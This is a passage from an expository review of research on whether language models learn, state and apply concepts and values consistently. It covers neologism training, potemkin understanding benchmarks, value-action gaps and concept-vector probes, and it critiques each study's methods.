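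In the best-known example, the team trained a new word for Gemma on single-sentence answers. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma made up an Ancient Greek origin for the word, meaning "not" or "without", and offered "no", "lack", "absence" and "void", among others. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though "lack" had looked like a failure. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed $(15.8 - 42.9)/(1.2 - 42.9) \approx 65\%$ of the gap between the usual length and the training length, while the new word closed 98%.

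A "lack" recipe for tiramisu read, in part, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt reports in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that Gemma doesn't adopt this clipped tone when explicitly asked for a single sentence. In that respect, "lack" describes the learned word better than the obvious English phrase does. "Lack" also cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

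Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, meaning words that look wrong to people but produce the right behaviour in a model. Asking for a "record" answer left the length unchanged, so the effect isn't just a reaction to an odd request. It is less certain that the effect is machine-only, because the experiment didn't include people, and a person asked for a "lack answer" might also leave things out.

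Apt synonyms can fail the same test. For a word trained on long answers, the model suggested "lengthy" and "extensive", which closed only 13% and 11% of the gap. On average across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap, while the best single synonym for each closed 39%.

Some synonyms may also reflect where training started more than what the model learned. The team started each new vector from an existing word, either "accurate" or "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The word that made the model overuse "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone".

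A smaller follow-up gives some evidence that a new word can move away from its starting point. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words on Mistral 7B, both starting from "general". The model offered "brief" and "succinct" for the word trained on short answers, and "childlike" and "simple" for the word trained on answers for children. There was no plug-in test, though, so these words could be apt but have little effect, like "lengthy".

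Longer descriptions did better than synonyms, closing 83% of the gap on average. Hewitt's team produced these by asking Gemma twelve questions and having Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the replies into an instruction. But the questions also asked Gemma to answer in the way it had been trained to, so the replies could demonstrate the behaviour as well as describe it, and Gemini might have inferred the meaning from the demonstration. The team suspects this happened with "like", where the replies were full of the word. Even so, that description closed only 32% of the gap, compared with 103% for the new word.

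A description can also pass plug-in evaluation while picking out the wrong cases. One word was trained on answers that were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. Its description was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. The description closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did, because a judge asked to rate wrongness will give gibberish a high score. Yet a fluent answer with a false date would be a good example of the trained concept but would break the instruction to use incomplete sentences.

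These experiments mostly test whether a model can produce a case rather than recognise one. A model that writes short answers on request may still be unable to sort other people's answers into short and long ones. The effect of the new words also depends somewhat on how the request is worded. Rephrasing the request reduced the average gap closed from 101% to 75% for five of the words, although training on several phrasings largely fixed this. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the word on questions about a trait as well as requests to display it, and lets the model produce the word itself. This is closer to how people use a word, and would make it easier to ask the model which of several answers the word fits.

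### New nouns that a model has never seen in use

After learning several nouns for objects, children come to expect that things with the same name will have the same shape. A child who sees one "zull" can then guess that other zulls will be shaped like it, even if their colours differ. Psychologists call such an expectation about categories in general an overhypothesis.

Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models develop the same expectation in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*. He trained models of 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters from scratch on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the three made-up adjectives stand for shape, colour and texture. Every blicket was "mundi", but blickets varied in colour and texture. There were 32 such nouns, each with a fixed shape.

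The models always chose correctly between two shape words for a trained noun. A probe predicted a noun's shape from the activations with 99.2% accuracy. For nouns that had never appeared in training, the models chose the designated shape 51 to 52% of the time, which is roughly chance.

Cacioli interprets this as a failure to form the overhypothesis, but the test couldn't show whether the model had formed it. The model was tested on which of two shapes belonged to a new noun before it had seen the noun with any shape. A child who expected all zulls to share a shape would still have to guess which shape it was. Cacioli also built an ideal statistical learner, which correctly inferred from the training sentences that shape was the consistent feature. That learner would know that zulls share a shape, but it would also have to guess which one.

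In a second, fairer test, Cacioli put one sentence about a zull in the prompt and checked how highly the model then ranked the right shape. The average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The sentence had made the shape word it contained more likely without associating it with zulls.

Even this doesn't isolate the missing expectation, because the models could barely distinguish the new nouns. Training had never adjusted the nouns' vectors, so their activations were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.999 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. A better experiment would use the method from neologism learning to train only the vector for "zull" on one or two sentences, then test whether the model predicts that the next zull will match earlier ones in shape more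 than in colour.

Some evidence suggests that a larger, pretrained model can use new nouns once their vectors have been trained. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) gives a handful of examples from Qwen3-VL, a model with 2 billion parameters, after vectors for "wug" and "wugs" were trained. In most of them, the model used the singular after "one" and the plural after a larger number. This is a rule of grammar, so the examples don't show which objects the model would call wugs.

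Cacioli's results do show a gap between encoding and use for the trained nouns. In four of the five versions of the training data, the right shape was never the model's most likely next word, even though the model preferred it in one-to-one comparisons with the alternatives and the probe could read it. The models had learned that a shape word came next in the sentence pattern, and their predictions depended mainly on this pattern.

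### Inferring a concept from a short list

A pretrained model can also infer a concept without further training. Given a list of four birds, it raises the probability that the next item is another bird. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, studied how this happens in five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using about a hundred categories for which people had listed members.

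They measured how the list changed the activations at its last word, compared with the same word on its own, and subtracted the change that any list would cause. They then tried to predict the remainder, $d$, from a simple formula:

$$d \approx A\,\bar{s}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average of the four words' initial vectors, and $A$ is a fixed matrix that strengthens some features and weakens others. The same matrix has to work for every category. In the earlier example with flying ability and feathers, the bat was 1.01 from the average bird and the penguin was 0.65 from it. If $A$ triples the weight of feathers, the bat's distance rises to about 3, while the penguin's stays at 0.65.

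The formula predicted the changes much better than one that could only rotate the average without reweighting it, even for categories left out when fitting $A$. A more flexible formula, whose reweighting could depend on the list, did no better. The fit is moderate in absolute terms, since just reordering a list changed $d$ enough that the two versions had a similarity of at most about 0.6. The reweighting also improved predictions of the models' actual next words in three of the five models, made no difference in one and made them worse in another. Steering gives more direct evidence, because adding an average of these changes for one category to a model's activations made other members of that category more likely.

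Unusual examples slow the process down. In an illustration from Gemma 2 2B, a list that began with well-known sports quickly moved the activations in the direction typical of sports, while a list that began with less typical sports took several examples to do so. An atypical case is weaker evidence of its category and, as in the penguin problem, is also less certain to have the category's properties.

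Lepori and colleagues point out that their account cannot explain how a model would form a truly new concept, because $A$ can only reweight features that the words' vectors already have. They also test mostly familiar categories, such as birds and sports, so the models may be finding a known category more than constructing one. Each case is a single word, whereas it usually takes a description to convey a case of curiosity or deception.

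### How far the results carry to larger models

How well a model learns from examples in a prompt seems to depend heavily on the model. Hewitt and colleagues gave models ten examples of a new word in the prompt, without training its vector. Gemma 3 4B closed 46% of the gap on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86%. So if a small model fails to learn a concept this way, that is only weak evidence that a stronger model would fail too. Cacioli's models have at most about a hundredth of the parameters of Gemma 3 4B and were trained only on artificial sentences. He argues that larger models would probably fail too, because his results didn't improve with size, but every learner has to guess on his test, so it can't show an effect of size.

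The influence of similarity may persist in larger models. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters judged property inheritance more accurately than the 2-billion-parameter version, at 85% compared with 79%. But accuracy on hard pairs in the swapping experiment fell by about the same amount in both, from 85% to 67% in the larger model and from 80% to 63% in the smaller. Two sizes from one family aren't enough to show what happens in models many times larger. People also extend properties to robins more readily than to penguins, so there is no strong reason to expect the effect to disappear as models improve.

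## Can a model state a concept correctly and still misapply it?

Sastre and Rosá taught a model to recast pupils' mistakes, but it recast correct sentences too. A model can also misapply a concept that it defines correctly.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to complete a four-line ABAB poem that was missing the last word of its third line. The first line ends in "out", so "stout" would have worked, but GPT-4o filled in "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that it doesn't.

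Someone who could explain the rhyme scheme and knew that the two words don't rhyme would be unlikely to offer "soft", though people write bad rhymes too. The team calls this kind of failure a potemkin, after the sham façades of Potemkin villages.

The example doesn't show why GPT-4o got this wrong. "Soft" sounds fairly close to "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines, so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong lines. Or it may be bad at finding rhymes, since it works with tokens and not sounds. Asking it just for a word that rhymes with "out" would help to distinguish a problem with following the ABAB pattern from a problem with rhyming.

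### Why an exam made for people may not work for models

The formal argument starts from the interpretations described earlier, where $f$ marks each text relevant to a concept as valid or invalid and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might hold, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of questions that rules out every mistaken interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_h$:

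$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku. Some think the lines have five, eight and five syllables, and others think any three lines totalling 17 syllables will do. An exam then needs only two poems, one with lines of five, eight and five syllables to catch the first mistake, and one with lines of six, six and five to catch the second. A student who rejects both must understand the syllable rule correctly.

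A model might count syllables correctly but also reject any poem that mentions a number. It would pass the exam by rejecting both poems, but would then reject a good haiku about two crows. Students don't make this mistake, so the examiner had no reason to test for it.

Mancoridis and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}_l$ for the set of interpretations that language models might hold, and conclude that a keystone set is a valid test for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. It would also be enough for $\mathcal{F}_l$ to be a subset of $\mathcal{F}_h$. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone set correctly but its interpretation $f$ still differs from the correct one, $f^*$.

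A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions drawn in the same way. The argument only casts doubt on inferring from that score, as we would with a person, that the model will cope with other tasks involving the same concepts.

This reasoning seems sound, but applying it requires knowing a keystone set for people. Mancoridis and colleagues use a correct definition, arguing that someone who can clearly define a haiku has understood the concept. But students often memorise a definition and then can't apply it. In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues say that a definition together with a few examples would give confidence that a person understands, although their benchmark still uses only the definition for this. If many people can define a concept and then misuse it, a definition isn't a keystone, and a model that does the same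 hasn't failed in an especially inhuman way.

### Defining 32 concepts and using them

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They include the haiku, Pareto optimality (an outcome in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it). The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B, and judged 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions to be correct.

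For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then looked at how it did on three tasks:

- **Classifying** meant saying whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The team wrote or collected the literary examples, economics PhD students wrote the game theory ones, and the examples of biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists labelled each pairing of a post and a bias, and the majority decided.
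- **Generating** meant producing an instance under extra constraints. For example, a model might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
- **Editing** meant changing or completing an example so that it became an instance, or stopped being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version prints 0.44 for classifying, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

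The classifying rate is not an ordinary error rate, however. A model that guessed would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the team doubled the errors to make guessing correspond to a rate of 1:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = 2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of answers were wrong. The doubling makes sense if a model either knows an answer or guesses at random between two options, because it would then be guessing on 55% of the questions and getting half of those right. But the team also describes the rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, and 55% is twice the true figure. They didn't double the other two rates, so classifying looks like the models' worst task, although the models made fewer errors on it than on the others.

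The next table shows the percentage of wrong answers in each domain, without the doubling, averaged over the seven models. The last row shows the reported overall rates.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Game theory has the fewest errors in classifying and by far the most in generating. DeepSeek-R1, for example, misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples, but 63% of the games it generated were wrong. The biases show the reverse, with the most errors in classifying and the fewest in generating. This pattern suggests that the errors don't come mainly from misunderstood concepts, because then we would expect a domain that is hard on one task to be hard on the others.

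The most likely explanation is that generating a game takes considerable skill beyond knowing the concept. One task requires a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, and sometimes no number may appear twice. A person who understood Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong without pencil and paper. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so it largely determines the overall editing rate.

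The models were good at writing examples of the biases, even though the task asked them to show two at once and avoid a third. They did much worse at matching the psychologists' verdicts on Reddit posts. But some of these apparent errors may be disagreements over borderline cases, since whether a worried post amounts to catastrophising is partly a matter of judgement.

Giving the tasks to people who can define the concepts would be the simplest way to settle how much of this is peculiar to models, but the benchmark has no human comparison. The team argues that the tasks aren't too hard by showing mistakes that people wouldn't make. GPT-4o, for example, correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. When asked for a length that would form a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave one that doesn't work, although any length between 5 and 9 would. Such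 examples are persuasive about the individual mistakes, but they were chosen for that purpose, so they can't show what share of the failures are of this kind.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a more demanding keystone would remove the problem. They required a model to give a correct definition and also classify up to four examples correctly, then counted it as understanding the concept if it got ten further questions right. The average share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples, which they call a modest gain. Ten out of ten is a harsh standard, since a model that answered each question correctly 85% of the time would meet it only about 20% of the time ($0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$). Still, most concepts fell short of that standard even after the model had classified four examples correctly, so it is reasonable to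 want more evidence than a definition and four examples before trusting one of these models with a concept.

### Does a model agree with its own examples?

A model might answer wrongly because it has a stable but mistaken idea of the concept, as with the student's five-eight-five haiku, or because it applies the concept inconsistently. To distinguish these, the team asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In separate prompts, they asked each model whether each example it had written was an instance. The incoherence score is the share of examples on which the model contradicted itself, again doubled so that random guessing would score 1.

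The overall score was 0.22, meaning that models contradicted themselves on 11% of their examples, but scores varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself on more than 30% of its examples. On game theory, Claude scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, scored only 0.03 and 0.04.

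The team infers that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. The test can't establish this, because it examines only models' outputs. A model could have a single, accurate representation of Pareto optimality, make a mistake while filling in the payoffs, and then recognise the mistake when asked about the result. GPT-4o's poem fits this explanation, since the model chose the wrong word but judged the rhyme correctly.

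A low score can also be misleading. Qwen2-VL gave inconsistent answers on only about 6% of its own examples, but it misclassified 33% of the benchmark's cases and failed 62% of the generating tasks. It may have had consistent misconceptions. Another possible explanation is that a model that chooses its own examples is likely to choose typical ones. For the concept "bird", it might choose robins and classify them all consistently, but still misclassify penguins.

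The potemkin rate counts errors but doesn't measure whether they follow a pattern, which matters for finding mismatches. The formal definition treats a model's interpretation as a fixed function, so the same poem always gets the same verdict. A model that often contradicts itself doesn't fit that definition well. Some of its errors will be scattered, and asking several times and taking the majority answer could remove them.

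### Letting the model set and mark its own questions

Collecting labelled examples is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic procedure. A model first answers a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. If it answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake added. The same model then marks the answers in separate prompts. It fails whenever it rejects an answer meant to be right or accepts one meant to be wrong.

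Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then made up a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two people were third cousins. It marked this answer wrong, but the answer was right, because the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both people.

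The procedure works without anyone knowing whether the answer was right. Here it was, so the model made a mistake in marking, whereas a wrong answer would have meant a mistake in answering. Some mistakes go uncounted, such as when a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the team describes the result as a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

The overall figure is 0.62, and halving it shows that 31% of the marks were not the intended ones. Individual models ranged from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

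The reasoning about lower bounds is correct for mistakes in general but not for misunderstandings of a concept, because someone who knows what a third cousin is can still lose count of the generations. The marking instructions also told the model to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so it might reject a right answer over a minor flaw in the explanation. A model may also be poor at introducing subtle errors or at spotting them. The results for o3-mini suggest that the measured failure rate depends heavily on the task, since o3-mini contradicted itself about its own examples only 1.5% of the time but failed the automatic test 33% of the time.

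### Newer models

All these rates are for models released in 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models from 2026. The early reasoning models had low incoherence scores, which is a reason to expect at least some of the results to have changed.

A related failure still occurs. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three newer models a four-stage test that began with working out the rules of invented physical worlds and putting them into a usable form. Only 6 of the 15 runs passed. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of its five runs, both because it dropped or distorted a rule it had stated correctly. GPT-5.5 failed three runs, all at the last stage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed four, going wrong from the first stage each time. Only Claude's failures clearly resemble potemkins. Two runs can't establish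 a rate, and rules that a model has just inferred are harder to retain than the definition of a haiku. But the two runs do show that a recent model can state a rule correctly and then lose part of it when applying it.

### Endorsing a value and choosing against it

Values such as loyalty and honesty are also concepts, and actions can be cases of them. A model can endorse loyalty in general and then recommend something disloyal. Several studies measure this gap by comparing models' stated values with their choices in concrete situations.

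Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, took 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and crossed them with 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work and religion, which gave 7,392 combinations. For each combination, a language model wrote one action in keeping with the value and one against it. The researchers then asked seven models, in separate prompts, how strongly they agreed with the value and which of the two actions they would choose.

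The headline measure, the alignment rate, ran from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. This sounds as if the models usually contradicted themselves, but in fact a model's choice differed from its stated value in only 14 to 19% of cases. The alignment rate is an F1 score that treats disagreement with a value as the outcome to detect. If $b$ is the number of cases where the model rejects the value both times and $m$ is the number of mismatches, then

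$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b + m}$$

GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,421 mismatches, so a score of 0.18 corresponds to a $b$ of about 155. In the remaining 5,800 or so cases, which the formula leaves out, it supported the value both times. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance lowers the scores. They calculate that random answers would score about 0.3 if 30% of responses were disagreements.

The mismatches follow a clear pattern that differs between models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the opposite, endorsing the value and choosing the action against it in 903 of 1,106 cases. A single alignment rate does not show this difference, and a fix for one model could make the other worse.

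Some of the mismatches probably come from errors in the dataset's actions. People from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 and judged that 88% correctly reflected the intended attitude to the value. The remaining 12% is not far below the mismatch rates of 14 to 19%. In one example, a model answered that it disagreed with "social power", defined as control over others, and then selected an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. The dataset labels this action as endorsing social power, but many people who dislike dominance would see it as ordinary management.

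The prompts also told the models to suppose they came from a particular country. GPT-4o-mini's alignment rate was 0.67 for the United States but 0.47 for the Philippines. The lower rate may depend more on how consistently the model role-plays a Filipino than on any values of its own.

### People show a similar gap

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used more realistic situations and included human participants. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible actions, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten broad values. From these, they built 15,000 questions with four options each. In one, a separated mother is upset that the father is taking their son to meet his new partner without consulting her. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to go over what they had agreed, focus on how much her son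 will enjoy the day, or remind the father of their family traditions.

Ten models and 47 people answered the questions and filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about their values. Each person answered about 107 of the questions. The average correlation between how highly a value scored on the questionnaire and how often it was chosen was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people, a small difference given that there were only ten values to correlate. Stated values and choices are evidently only loosely connected in people too.

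The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair, and the average profile of 47 people also correlated with theirs at 0.99. Huang and colleagues attribute the agreement among models to the way companies train them, but training alone wouldn't explain why the human average matches so closely. Some kinds of action are probably better advice. Proposing a meeting is sensible whether the mother cares most about tradition, security or her son's happiness, so choosing it reveals little about her values.

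*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers on the same questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models tended to give lower priority to abstract values concerned with society at large and higher priority to practical and personal ones, such as independence and the welfare of people close by. The models may systematically fail to recognise abstract values in particular situations. The shift could just as well occur because everyday conflicts offer more chances to help a friend than to reform society.

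Results also depend on how the model is asked. In Huang and colleagues' study, rewording the questionnaire changed the models' scores by 9.3% on average, whereas rewording the concrete questions changed their choices by only 2.5%. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on the method of asking. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) makes a closer comparison by asking a model which values its advice should encourage in a given situation, then having it write advice for that same situation, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. Any remaining gap can't be due to the difference between values in general and values in a particular case.

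### Misapplying a value or outweighing it

A choice against a stated value can arise in two ways, and only one of them involves getting the concept wrong. Suppose a model scores each action $a$ by adding up how far it expresses each value, $s_i(a)$, multiplied by the weight $w_i$ that the model gives to that value:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(a)$$

Suppose a friend gives a terrible wedding speech and asks what you thought of it. Honesty has a weight of 2 and kindness a weight of 1. Telling him the truth scores 1 for honesty and −3 for kindness, which totals $2 - 3 = -1$. Saying that the guests will remember it for years, which is true but misleading, scores 0 for both, so its total is 0. A model with these weights prefers the misleading reply, even though it ranks honesty above kindness and has judged the honesty of both replies correctly.

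A second model might misapply the concept by rating the evasive reply as fully honest because it contains no false statement. It gives the reply 1 for honesty, for a total of 2, and makes the same choice as the first model. The difference can be detected only by asking both models which reply is more honest.

Huang and colleagues tested this by naming a value and telling four models to pick the option that best expressed it. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time, nearly as often as two experts, who averaged 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions. Guessing would have given 25%. Misapplied values can therefore explain only a small part of why the questionnaire answers and the choices correlated so weakly. Most of the gap must come from other considerations, including how good the advice was and how the questionnaire was worded.

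The same four models did slightly worse when told to answer as someone who strongly holds the named value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance and treat it as a gap between knowing and doing. But even a very ambitious person doesn't take the most ambitious option every time, so a good impersonation would sometimes choose something else.

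The high recognition rate has a limitation that most of these studies share. Language models wrote the actions, and the two used here, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, were also among the four models tested. They were instructed to make each action clearly express its value and differ from the others, which favours typical cases. Comforting a friend, for example, is easy to recognise as benevolence. Refusing to lend money to a friend who gambles would be a harder case to test.

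## Do directions learned from a concept's definition respond to its cases?

Questionnaires and multiple-choice tests measure only what a model outputs, while concept vectors let researchers test what happens inside it. They can build a vector from language about a concept, such as its name or definition, and check whether it also responds to stories about particular cases. In open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, directions learned from abstract descriptions of a value respond more to stories about that value than other values' directions do. It is less clear whether they distinguish real cases of the value from stories that merely bring it to mind.

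### A vector from a single word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, needed vectors for many concepts in Anthropic's Claude models and found a very cheap way to make them. The prompt is simply "Tell me about dust." Lindsey recorded the activations at the last token before the model's reply, then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words:

$$v_{\text{dust}} = h_{\text{dust}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h_b$$

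Here $h_b$ is the activation for the baseline word $b$. The subtraction removes what all the prompts share, such as a user asking for information and a reply about to begin. The prompt doesn't define dust or give an example of it, so the vector depends on what the model already associates with the word.

Lindsey studied introspection by adding one of these vectors to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". With the vector for "secrecy", it mentioned concealment, hiddenness and privacy. The vectors are therefore closely connected to their words and to words with similar meanings.

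Lindsey's study doesn't show whether its concept vectors respond to cases. In the experiment closest to a detection test, the prompt told the model to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. The model's activations became more similar to the aquarium vector, but the prompt contained the word. A test of cases would need something like a description of fish swimming behind thick glass, without the word "aquarium".

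Lindsey also warns that the vectors "may carry other meanings", and there is some evidence that they do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applied the same method to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The direction along which the vectors varied most explained 18.4% of their variance and wasn't specific to any one concept. It nearly matched a direction that favours words like "facts" and "knowledge" over words like "confused" and "ambiguous", so it may reflect how confidently the model can talk about a topic. If so, a vector for a familiar topic might respond to confident, factual writing on any subject.

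The choice of baseline words can have a similar effect. Most of Lindsey's 100 words name physical things, such as desks, gondolas and glaciers. Suppose one number in the activations measures how abstract a topic is, and it averages 0.2 for the baseline words but is 1 for "betrayal". Subtracting the baseline average leaves 0.8 in the betrayal vector. An essay on loyalty would then score higher than one on gravel, partly because loyalty is abstract.

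### Example sentences in place of the word

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made vectors from words and from example sentences in Llama 3.1 8B. For five nouns, including "dust" and "origami", they followed Lindsey's method but averaged the activations over all tokens in the prompt. For five other concepts, they took the difference in mean activations between 20 sentences that express the concept and 20 that express a contrasting one. For betrayal, "My friend revealed my secret to everyone" is a positive example and "My friend kept my secret safe" is a negative one.

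This betrayval vector comes from cases, some of which don't use the word "betrayal". Reversing it should give a direction towards loyalty, whereas a word-derived vector has no obvious opposite because its baseline is a mixture of unrelated words. When Lindsey injected reversed vectors into Claude, the words Claude claimed to notice followed no discernible pattern.

The contrasting sentences can also introduce problems. In one pair for the concept of a shutdown, one sentence tells the model that it is about to be shut down and the other that it is not, so the vector may partly represent the absence of "not". *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026), which builds vectors from pairs of stories, points out that a concept's label doesn't determine a direction on its own, because different opposites can yield different directions.

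These experiments can't show which method gives a vector that responds better to cases, because Hahami and colleagues used the two methods on different concepts and only injected the vectors, without using them to score new texts. In one task, the model had to say which of ten sentences had received the injection. It reached 100% accuracy with both the "origami" vector, made from a word, and the "recursion" vector, made from sentences, at each vector's best settings. But the model could succeed by detecting any disturbance, whatever the vector represented.

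### Training a probe on descriptions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from abstract language responds to concrete events. They used ten values (patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest) and six models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated to it. The prompt for the relevant sentences required every one to use the value's name. One of them says that understanding patriotism means recognising its power to unite diverse people, while an unrelated sentence describes children playing in a park at sunset. A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and these explanations became the training texts. (The article's main text says that GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Its appendix says that each tested model wrote its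 own, and gives an example from Qwen3-8B.)

GPT-4o next gave every word in the explanations a score from 0 to 6 for how much it brings the value to mind in context. In the explanation of the patriotism sentence, "patriotism" scored 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3. A linear probe learned to predict these scores from the activations $x$:

$$P(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Training chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the following loss, where $y$ is GPT-4o's score:

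$$L = \text{average of } (y - P(x))^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the probe predicts 4.5 for a word with a score of 6, the squared error is 2.25. For a word with a score of 0, any negative value of $w \cdot x + b$ gives a prediction of 0, so there is no error. The last term penalises large weights, so the probe tends to use only some of the thousands of numbers in the activations. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001.

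They trained a probe at every layer on 90% of the explanations and kept the layer whose probe's predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's scores on the other 10%. This layer was usually in the middle of the model, such as layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, but in Gemma 2 9B it was layer 8 of 42.

The relevant and unrelated training texts differ in more than whether they concern the value. The explanations of patriotism name and discuss an abstract idea, while an explanation of the park scene is about something concrete. A probe could therefore get many of the scores roughly right just by detecting the value's name or talk of abstract ideas.

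Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, designed their training data to avoid this kind of shortcut. They took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, one person announces he aims to reach a million followers, and another says she needs her followers to see something. The two sentences have much the same structure, so a probe can't tell them apart by genre. In Llama 3 8B, probes reading the last token had accuracy close to chance before the first layer, where the token's vector carries no context, and well above chance in later layers. But these probes learned from concrete examples, so they can't show whether learning from a description would be enough.

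### From descriptions to events

At their first level, abstract–abstract, Zhang and colleagues test the probes on held-out explanations like those used in training. At the second, abstract–concrete, they use descriptions of events, some written by GPT-4o and others taken from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN news. There were between 80 and 170 texts for each value.

The researchers scored all ten sets of texts with each of the ten probes, then compared the matched probe's score on each set with the highest score from any other probe. If the curiosity probe averages 2.0 on the curiosity stories and the next-highest probe averages 1.5, the margin is $(2.0 - 1.5)/2.0 = 25\%$. In all six models, the margins were significantly above zero for events as well as explanations.

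This is the study's strongest result, and the problem with the training texts doesn't explain it. A probe that detected only abstract discussion wouldn't be expected to score its own value's stories higher than the other nine probes do. The probes must have learned something specific to each value that also appears in descriptions of events. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same texts for relevance, and their ratings were highly consistent with the probes' scores, so the finding doesn't depend only on GPT-4o's version of each value.

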